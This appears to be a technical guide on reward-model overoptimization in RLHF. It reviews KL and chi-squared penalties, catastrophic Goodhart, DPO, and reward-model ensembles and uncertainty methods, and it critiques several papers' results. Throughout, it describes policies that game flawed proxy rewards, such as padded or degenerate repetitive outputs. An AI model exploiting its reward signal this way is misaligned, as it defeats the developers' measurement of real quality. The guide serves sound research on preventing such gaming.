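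Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers reported the best of up to five coefficients per model, while the unpenalized runs had no coefficient to tune. They also didn't compare these policies at equal KL, so the results don't directly contradict the earlier curves. And they made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's built-in restraint had no effect. Their unpenalized policies may therefore have drifted more than the earlier ones, leaving more for an explicit penalty to correct. Coste and colleagues also compared penalty sizes in their work on ensembles.

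Even if early stopping and a KL penalty give equally good policies, early stopping takes fewer runs to tune. A developer can save checkpoints from a single unpenalized run and compare them across a range of KL values, whereas comparing fixed penalties takes one run per coefficient. However, a penalized run tends to settle near some KL value, so exactly when training ends matters less. Early stopping needs a trigger, such as a KL limit, a drop in quality on freshly labeled responses, or a reward-hacking detector.

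How much a penalty helps also depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school math problems with two kinds of reward. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52% to 44%. When a small language model graded the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 2% accuracy during training without a penalty, but reached 56% with one. They did not tune the penalty coefficient for these tests, and stopping early could have avoided some of that fall.

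This difference helps explain why practice varies. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two openly available models from 2025, were trained without the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi K2 was trained with it. A reward model trained on human comparisons is more like the language-model grader than like the program, so the case for some restraint is stronger when training against a reward model.

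### When a small KL allows a large error

The experiments above involve particular reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines more generally when limiting KL can protect quality. It treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether the limit can protect quality depends on how often the error is extremely large.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are an example. If the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

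To build such a policy, choose a very high threshold t and take all the responses that score above it. Raise their combined probability to 10/t, and scale down all other responses evenly to make room. The chosen responses each score more than t, so they add about (10/t) × t = 10 points or more to the average. The cost in KL is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

As t grows, the factor 10/t shrinks and the logarithm grows. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. With t = 1,000, the policy gives one of these high-scoring responses 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is less than 0.2 nats. With t = 100,000, it gives one once in 10,000 responses, and the KL divergence is less than 0.003 nats. Both policies raise the average score by about 10 points or more.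 If the probability were e^(−t) instead, which is a light tail, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats for each policy.

The same construction works with any number in place of 10, so the proxy reward has no upper limit even though the policy remains almost identical to the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can barely change at such a small KL. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A larger λ doesn't prevent it, because λ multiplies a KL that is close to zero. The exact solution is also undefined, because Z becomes infinite.

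This proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. With a fixed coefficient, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and proxy reward will both keep growing, so quality could still improve. They are more worried about a hard cap or a target KL. In their toy model, a policy at its KL limit can still raise its score by making rare exploits more extreme while undoing changes that had improved ordinary responses. Limiting scores to a fixed range prevents catastrophic Goodhart but hides real differences when true quality has extreme values.

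The optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as λ approaches zero if quality has no upper limit and if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Gao and colleagues worked out a simple case of this.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on the random strings and the larger model's scores on the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, which would make them light-tailed. The larger model's scores on the random strings were ambiguous.

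Random samples can miss rare, very high scores, so the researchers also searched directly for strings that the larger reward model overrated. The highest-scoring string they found got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. But the chat model was so unlikely to write this string that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. A stronger search might find worse examples, but there is no sign that these two reward models have the heavy tails that would make a KL penalty useless.

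The favorable result for light-tailed errors also assumes that quality and error are independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails in practice, because quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They give an example in which the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But as the required score rises, nearly all the responses that reach it are mediocre ones with large errors, so quality stops improving.

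The padded answer in the three-response example is a more extreme case, because the most overrated response is also the worst. A developer can look for a few absurdly high scores and fix the reward model if they appear, but finding none doesn't show that the penalty is strong enough.

### A penalty that rises faster for rare responses

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, do without the independence assumption. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards are correlated across responses from the reference policy. To keep the policy close, they use the chi-squared divergence instead of KL:

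$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} - 1\right]$$

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, minus one. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in a hundred, the KL is 4.6 and the chi-squared divergence is 99. If the reference policy gives it one time in a million, the KL only triples, to 13.8, while the chi-squared divergence rises to nearly a million. A chi-squared penalty therefore discourages the policy much more strongly from favoring responses that the labels hardly cover.

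Let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards, and measure each gain in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is because the proxy reward is the sum of a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy with a given chi-squared divergence can raise the remainder by at most √χ² of its standard deviations, so any further proxy gain must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees no true gain.

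The theorem suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the reward, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger. But it guarantees little at the distances language-model training usually covers, so the practical case for chi-squared rests on experiments. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so at a KL of 6 nats it is at least 402. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 12 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any true gain. Best-of-1,000, which is also about 6 nats, raises a normally distributed score by only 3.2 standard deviations.

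Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model providing the true reward. They trained with five random seeds per setting and chose the best coefficient for each penalty. The initial policy had a true reward of 16.37. After training, the median was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty, and 9.16 with no penalty, so having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The difference between the two penalties, 0.13, is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27. Results with chi-squared were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the evidence that it gives better policies is weak.

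Their other proposal, occupancy-measure regularization, is meant for tasks with many steps. It compares how often two policies end up in each situation and what they do there, whereas an ordinary penalty compares only the probabilities of their actions in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step was a small change in actions but eventually led to dangerous blood sugar levels. Penalizing changes in occupancy gave a large improvement over the initial policy in that simulation, while penalizing changes in actions gave none. The two methods are equivalent for a language model that answers a single prompt. They could differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but the researchers did not test language models on such tasks.

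### Reference resets and gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues compared an ordinary KL penalty with reference resets, mostly every 200 steps, and with gradient regularization, which replaced the KL penalty altogether in their main comparison. Gradient regularization penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which is larger when small changes to the policy's weights would raise the reward faster. This steers training toward flat regions, where such changes make little difference to the reward.

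True quality should change gradually between similar responses, so if the proxy reward changes sharply between them, such as when a few extra brackets turn a bad grade into a good one, the reward model is probably wrong. To apply the penalty, the training program computes the gradient, moves the weights a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows which way the gradient grows. In a math experiment, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

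The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so it doesn't strictly apply to text. It also gives no protection against a reward model that is wrong across a wide, flat region. For example, a reward model that overrates every long answer by about the same amount might have no sharp changes to avoid.

The table shows the percentage of responses that beat a reference response. For summaries, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters provided the labels and the final judgments. For instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano did both.

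| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | – | – | – | – | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
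| KL penalty with resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 58.4 | – | – | – | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

On summaries, resets beat the ordinary penalty by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. In a plot of gold reward against KL for the smallest Pythia model, resets gave a higher gold reward than any fixed coefficient tested. So the gold reward at a given KL depends on the training method as well as the reward model, and a different method can improve it.

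This is surprising because resets should have the same effect as a smaller coefficient if every round reaches its optimum. To test this, the researchers kept the original reference policy and lowered λ on a matching schedule. This worked better than a constant λ but not as well as resets. They think the path the policy takes matters. Late in each round, after the score had leveled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next round started from a region where the reward model was more reliable.

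Gradient regularization did best on all three instruction-following models. On summaries, it scored 58.4%, below both the ordinary KL penalty and resets. That score was the best from a side experiment that tried four regularization strengths with one seed each. No method did best in every comparison, so a developer has reason to test resets or gradient regularization but not to assume that either will help.

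The researchers also repeated the process from fine-tuning through reward-model training for the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction model, to get three different reward models. The policies trained with a KL penalty won 25%, 28% and 39% of their comparisons. With the same reward model, switching between the KL penalty, resets and gradient regularization changed the result by at most six points, so the starting model and its reward model mattered more than the choice of method. Gradient regularization did best with the two weaker reward models, while resets did best with the strongest.

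### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the same exact solution. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \lambda \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between two responses' rewards. The developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons without sampling new responses. The coefficient λ remains in the training loss and is still supposed to limit KL.

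A KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compares DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, on 92,000 comparisons of summaries, with seven values of the penalty weight λ. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the KL grew. With the weaker penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this than the other two methods, and the largest model did better than the smallest.

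The researchers judged quality on 256 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about three percentage points. Small differences between neighboring checkpoints could be noise, but the same pattern appeared across methods and model sizes.

One cause is that a comparison constrains only the two responses in it. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference policy gives the first two equally often. One labeler prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. Any policy that gives those two equal probability then minimizes the DPO loss. A policy that gives each half the time has the same loss as one that gives each 5% of the time and the third response, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy would generate the third response, and the KL penalty would apply to it. DPO trains only on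 the responses in the dataset, so its loss does not rise when the policy shifts toward the third.

For DPO and SLiC, the training loss was not a useful guide to the quality of the policy's responses, and neither was how accurately its implied rewards predicted human choices. Developers using a direct method should therefore save several checkpoints during the first pass through the data and compare their outputs.

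### Strong penalties before further training

Some developers use DPO first and then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger λ in the DPO stage makes the reinforcement learning stage less safe, even though it keeps the policy closer to the original reference.

They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO, using coefficients of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version on math problems against three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They measured true reward by accuracy on the problems. To measure damage, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values and summed how far the proxy exceeded the true reward over the run. Damage rose with the coefficient, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

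The experiment is too small to establish this, because the paper reports three totals and no repeated runs. Three numbers shuffled at random fall in increasing order one time in six, so the reported significance level of below 0.05 is not justified. The second-stage penalty also grew with the first-stage coefficient, so the difference cannot be attributed to the first stage alone.

The damage measure has problems too. By this measure, the proxy was behind true quality for most of training, and the total leaves out those periods. In the run with the smallest coefficient, the gap reached about −3 million. Since the measure divides by the starting reward, a starting value close to zero could produce a number that size.

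Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a strong DPO penalty makes responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. But the variety of the responses, measured by entropy, was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82), and responses from the most heavily penalized version were closer to the training data. The proof meant to show that a larger penalty coefficient reduces entropy shows the reverse. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with the coefficient, from 1.80 to 2.09, which might be worth following up with more runs.

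The paper recommends keeping the KL coefficient below about 1.08. Developers shouldn't use that figure as a limit, because it comes from a curve with three free parameters fitted to three points, and such a curve would fit almost any increasing set of results.

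## Building a reward-model ensemble and penalizing disagreement

A KL penalty does not depend on how reliable the reward model is on the responses the policy is moving toward. A reward-model ensemble can restrain the policy more selectively. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. This worked well in the first experiments with language models, but in a 2026 comparison a three-member ensemble often did worse than a single reward model.

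### Training the members and aligning their scores

Coste and colleagues build an ensemble by copying one fine-tuned language model k times and training each copy on all the comparisons, with the same settings but a different random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons about equally well, and the seed affects which one each copy learns.

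Training each member on a different subset of the data would make the members more varied but less accurate, so every member in these experiments trained on all of it. The members can still make the same mistake, and then there is no disagreement to penalize. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recounts that Gleave and Irving found only a weak relation between their ensemble's uncertainty and its errors, which they blamed partly on its members sharing one base model.

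Before combining the scores, the developer has to give them a common zero for each prompt, because Bradley-Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt and so leaves each member's zero arbitrary. One member might score the answers to a cooking question around 6 and another around −2, even if both rank the answers identically. These offsets don't affect how the average ranks the answers, since they shift every answer to that question equally, but they can distort the minimum, the median and the variance, which depend on how one member's score compares with another's.

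The most direct fix is to have each member score a few of the reference policy's responses to the prompt, then subtract the average of those scores from that member's scores for the prompt. For every member, a score of zero then means that a response is as good as the reference policy's usual answer. The developer can compute these averages once, before optimization starts.

Another option is to keep the constants small during training. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, adds a loss term that penalizes the square of the sum of each pair's two scores, pulling that sum toward zero. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked, because without it the members' scores can vary widely for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

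### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules. If r₁ to r_k are the members' scores for a response, the combined scores are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = R_{\text{mean}} - w\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The third rule, uncertainty weighting, subtracts w times the variance of the members' scores. Many papers write λ for this weight, but here λ remains the coefficient of the KL penalty. Suppose five members score two responses to the same prompt:

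| | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Uncertainty-weighted, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 2.00 |
| Response B | 4.0, 3.5, 1.0, 0.5, 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.43 |

The mean ranks B above A, and the other two rules reverse that order. With uncertainty weighting, A ranks above B only when w exceeds about 0.21.

The same example shows why the common zero matters. Subtracting 10 from both of the first member's scores makes them −8.0 for A and −6.0 for B. B still scores two points higher than A with that member and 0.4 higher on average. But the first member now gives the lowest score to both A and B, so the worst-case scores are also −8.0 and −6.0. The uncertainty-weighted scores become about −8.0 and −5.4. B now ranks higher under both cautious rules, although no member's score difference between A and B has changed.

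Under the mean, one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for the policy to exploit. The worst case prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no weight to tune. But a single low score is then enough to give a good response a low score overall. Uncertainty weighting uses all the scores, but the right w depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so a developer who switches to reward models with more spread-out scores has to lower w.

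### What five members gained

For their main experiments, Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters each, on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They did this both with accurate gold labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped, and compared each ensemble with the average result of its members used individually.

With best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% when the labels were accurate and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Neither cautious rule led to overoptimization. Averaging the rewards did when the labels were noisy, but its final score was still well above that of a single reward model.

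The 75% figure overstates what a careful developer would gain. With noisy labels, quality under a single reward model peaked and began to fall before n reached 12,500, so a smaller n would have narrowed the gap. The advantage also looks smaller as a win rate. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's choice above the single model's on 57.8% of prompts for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for uncertainty weighting. These figures are so close that nearly all the gain must have come from using five models rather than from penalizing their disagreement.

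The penalty helped more with PPO. When the ensemble members had 1.3 billion parameters, the policy trained on their mean reward won 56% of its comparisons with policies trained on single models, and the policy trained with uncertainty weighting won 63%. With 7-million-parameter members, the figures were 51% and 59%. The standard deviations are about 3 to 4 percentage points, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

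A likely reason is that PPO can steer the policy toward responses that some members overrate. With noisy labels, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold during training when PPO optimized the ensemble's mean reward, but only about 20% with uncertainty weighting at w = 0.1.

Even so, the cautious rules fully prevented overoptimization under PPO only with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of quality. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse. The ensemble allowed a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong, which left the policy freer to improve. When the researchers extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000, the gold score under the ensembles stayed close to its best.

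Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three were noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of w gave similar results, and the ensembles still helped when 35% of the labels were wrong. However, the researchers flipped labels at random, even on pairs where one response was clearly better. People disagree mostly about close pairs, so human noise may affect an ensemble differently.

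### What the gain is worth in labels

Coste and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons while keeping the reward models at 44 million parameters. Using an ensemble improved results on top of the gains from more data. They plotted final gold scores but did not work out how many comparisons a single model would need to match an ensemble.

Reward grows slowly with labels, which suggests that an ensemble could be worth a large number of them. In the earlier example based on the formula of Aouad and colleagues, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raised the ceiling on the gain by about 20%. If a 30% higher gold score meant a 30% larger gain, an ensemble would be worth more than ten times the labels. That figure is too optimistic to plan with, because a percentage increase in a gold score depends on where its zero is, and because the formula describes the best achievable result, which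 these small reward models probably fall well short of.

A developer can measure the saving by training one reward model on all the labels and an ensemble on a random half of them, then optimizing a policy against each and comparing the two policies at their best checkpoints. If the ensemble's policy is at least as good, the ensemble needs at most half as many labels as the single model for that task.

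### How strong the penalty should be

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from one principle. It treats the reward of a response as a probability distribution, which the members' scores approximate. To score the response, it considers replacing this distribution with others and takes the lowest value of the average reward plus a penalty of λ for every nat of KL divergence between the replacement and the original. Taking the lowest value favors more pessimistic distributions, while the penalty limits how far they move from the original.

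The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by e^(−r/λ) and rescaling, so that low rewards count for more. Substituting this back gives

$$R = -\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\lambda}\right)$$

When λ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution much, and R is close to the mean. As λ approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and R becomes the worst case. If the distribution is normal, R is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ, which is uncertainty weighting with w = 1/(2λ).

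Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the adversary and the KL penalty, which would spare the developer from tuning w. They recommend this as a default for small ensembles but note that the normal approximation fails when λ is small. For response B in the example, λ = 1 gives 1.54 by the full formula and 1.43 by the approximation. With λ = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.66 and the approximation gives −7.3, far below the lowest score from any member. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 from the PPO experiments, w would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used.

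The full formula doesn't have this problem. At λ = 0.01 it gives B a score of 0.52, almost the same as the worst case. The two coefficients also don't have to be equal, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge, because one limits how far the policy moves and the other reflects distrust of the reward model. A developer who sets them separately again has a weight to tune.

The derivation doesn't prove that penalizing uncertainty is right, either. The same researchers get a nearly identical formula with the signs reversed, which gives uncertain responses a bonus, when they start from a standard Bayesian account of KL-penalized training. The penalty comes from assuming an adversary, which is sensible when the policy is searching for responses the reward model overrates. The researchers ran no experiments to test the penalty formula.

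They also calculate how imprecisely a small ensemble estimates variance. If the scores are normally distributed, the estimate has a relative error of √(2/(k−1)), which is about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. When a policy chooses among thousands of responses, some will have a low variance only because five overoptimistic scores happened to be close together.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

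An ensemble of five full reward models needs five training runs, memory for five networks, and five scores for every response. Several cheaper methods avoid some of this cost:

| Method | How it estimates uncertainty | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter ensemble | Trains several small sets of added weights on one frozen network | Still needs a separate pass through the network for each member |
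| Several heads on a shared backbone | Runs the large network once, then several small scoring networks | All heads depend on the same features, so none can detect what those features miss |
| Dropout | Scores a response repeatedly, ignoring a random part of its features each time | The variation comes from one trained network |
| Bayesian final layer | Calculates how precisely the labels determine the final layer's weights | Ignores uncertainty in the rest of the network |
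| Merged weights | Averages several trained networks into one | No longer produces any measure of disagreement |

*RewardUQ* compares the first four of these methods: adapters, heads, dropout in a model trained with DPO, and a Bayesian final layer. The researchers started from either general Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork reward models built on them. They trained on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs.

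Each method gave every response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counted as confident if the ranges for the two responses didn't overlap. The main measure rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident wrong ones. The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but separate heads did better when trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three datasets.

The starting model mattered more than the method. Separate heads and the Bayesian layer improved greatly when they started from a Skywork reward model, because they rely on features they cannot change. They did worse than adapters and dropout, which change more of the network, when they started from a general language model. A developer with few labels should therefore consider starting from an existing reward model. But the Skywork models had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, so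 this approach reduces the need for new labels by relying on a very large existing set.

The researchers left out ensembles of separately trained full models, and they did not optimize a policy against any of the methods. Their results show which uncertainty estimates are informative on a fixed set of test pairs. Optimization pushes a policy toward unusual responses, and the methods could rank differently on those.

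Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did test a final-layer method during optimization. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, or feature vector h, from which its final layer computes the score. They estimate uncertainty as

$$U = b\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

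The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, and b and c are constants. U is small when the labeled data contains many responses with features similar to those of the response being scored. Suppose every feature vector has length one and b and c both equal 1. A response whose features match those of 99 labeled responses and are unrelated to those of the others has an uncertainty of 0.1. If its features are unrelated to those of every labeled response, its uncertainty is 1. Developers need to compute M only once, but this requires the reward model's training data, which they often lack when someone else trained the model.

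In a test with a gold model, this uncertainty rose along with the gap between proxy and gold reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, particularly on summaries, and using five didn't fix this. The researchers then trained policies on human preference data and had GPT-4 and people judge the results. With the same kind of penalty on each response, the final-layer policy beat the ensemble's policy on 64% of summaries and lost on 26%. In dialogue it won 39.5% and lost 31%. However, the final-layer policy used a single 7-billion-parameter reward model, which may simply have been more accurate than the ensemble's smaller models.

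The full method, AdvPO, penalizes the policy as a whole. It scores all of the policy's responses, relative to a set of reference responses, using the most pessimistic final layer of the reward model that is still plausible given the labels. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO on 75% of summaries and lost on 18%. It also beat a version without reference responses by 74% to 17%, so the references account for much of its success on summaries. If people have to write them, the method requires additional human work.

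In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merge weights so that only one reward model has to run. They copy parts of a network into eight "experts", train these on the comparisons, and average them back into one network. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the two larger versions generally reached higher gold scores than an earlier weight-averaging method and than four-member ensembles under all three combination rules. Quality still declined after its peak, but much less than with an ordinary reward model.

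The reward models in this work were weak, so the result is hard to generalize. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary reward model predicted people's choices only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The ensembles reached about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. The gold model learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it could have picked up the same labeling errors.

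### Discounting updates that a small error would reverse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) looks at a narrower kind of error, in which the reward model changes the sign of a response's advantage. In the paper's training method, the advantage is the response's score minus the average score of the eight responses sampled for the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so reward-model errors that change the sign do the most direct harm.

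They calculate how much the final layer's weights would have to change to flip that sign. Changing the weights by a distance ε can change a response's advantage by at most ε times the distance between its features and the group's average features. The smallest change that flips the sign is therefore

$$\Delta = \frac{|\text{advantage}|}{\text{distance of features from group average}}$$

Training multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which moves it toward zero by ε times the feature distance, and past zero if the advantage is smaller than that amount. Suppose the amount is 0.4 for three responses with advantages of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2. The advantages become 1.6, 0.1 and −0.2, so the policy still learns to favor the first response, barely changes for the second, and learns to avoid the third. The developer chooses ε indirectly, by setting the share of responses in each batch whose advantages should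 change sign.

The method needs only one reward model, adds almost no time, and doesn't require the original preference data. Ono and colleagues compared it with a three-member ensemble, AdvPO, and BSPO, which keeps the policy close to responses the reference policy would plausibly write. The table shows the percentage of responses that beat a reference response according to a gold model.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
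|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Single reward model | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Three-member ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Sign robustness | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

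Sign robustness did best in five of the six settings, though its lead was small in some, and several of the other methods' results come from a single run. Surprisingly, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summarization tasks, and with the smallest policy it did worse than no reinforcement learning. One sample summary from that policy was mostly the word "help" repeated.

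This conflicts with the earlier success of ensembles, and differences in design may explain part of the conflict. The ensemble had three members, which Coste and colleagues found noticeably worse than four. It penalized the standard deviation instead of the variance, and its members were smaller than the single reward model. For the smallest policy, three members as large as the single model gave 5.9%, so member size was not the main problem there. Developers should therefore compare an ensemble with a single reward model on their own task before relying on the ensemble.

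The gain from sign robustness is also smaller than it looks in the first column. With the single reward model, the Pythia 1B policy reached 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%. The sign-robust policy peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Compared with stopping the single-model run at its peak, sign robustness adds about six points and makes the timing matter much less. It still needs a KL penalty, since quality collapsed with or without sign robustness at a coefficient of 0.001. A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage and ignored the features reached 54.3%.

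Ono and colleagues varied the number of comparisons for the same policy, which allows a rough estimate of how many labels sign robustness saves. Sign robustness reached 60.0% with 116,000 comparisons, while ordinary training reached 63.3% with about 580,000. That would be a nearly fivefold reduction in labels compared with training that continues past the peak, but a much smaller one compared with training that stops in time. The benefit didn't hold with 2.3 million comparisons, where ordinary training reached 64.1% and sign robustness 56.1% at best, though these larger tests were single runs.

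Tuning the method may use up some of the labels it saves. On Pythia 1B with 116,000 comparisons, the final win rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the share of signs reversed, and reversing 40% worked best. On Qwen 1.5B, the best share was 10%, the lowest tested. The researchers chose the share by checking win rates with the gold model, but a developer would need new human judgments instead.

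## Checking whether the ensemble's members make the same mistakes

An ensemble protects against errors that differ between its members, so it helps less when they share more of their error. For example, if all five members of an ensemble overrate long answers by two points, the spread of their scores doesn't change, and the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores are all two points too high.

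### How much error averaging can remove

Suppose every member's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the average of k members then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

To derive this, add up k variances of σ² and k(k−1) covariances of ρσ², then divide by k². The second term shrinks as the developer adds members, but the first doesn't. The table shows how much of a single member's error variance remains:

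| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 73% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 64% | 91% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

Averaging five ensemble members with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single member's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five members reduces it only to 68%, and adding more members cannot bring it below 60%.

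As the correlation ρ between the members' errors rises, the members disagree less. The expected variance among their scores is σ²(1−ρ)(k−1)/k, which for five members falls from 0.80σ² at ρ = 0 to 0.32σ² at ρ = 0.6. The ensemble looks more certain, although the error variance of its average has more than tripled.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that averaging reward models closes the gap between optimizing a proxy and optimizing the gold reward, at a rate of one over the square root of the number of models. The gap can close completely only if the models share no error, as in the ρ = 0 column.

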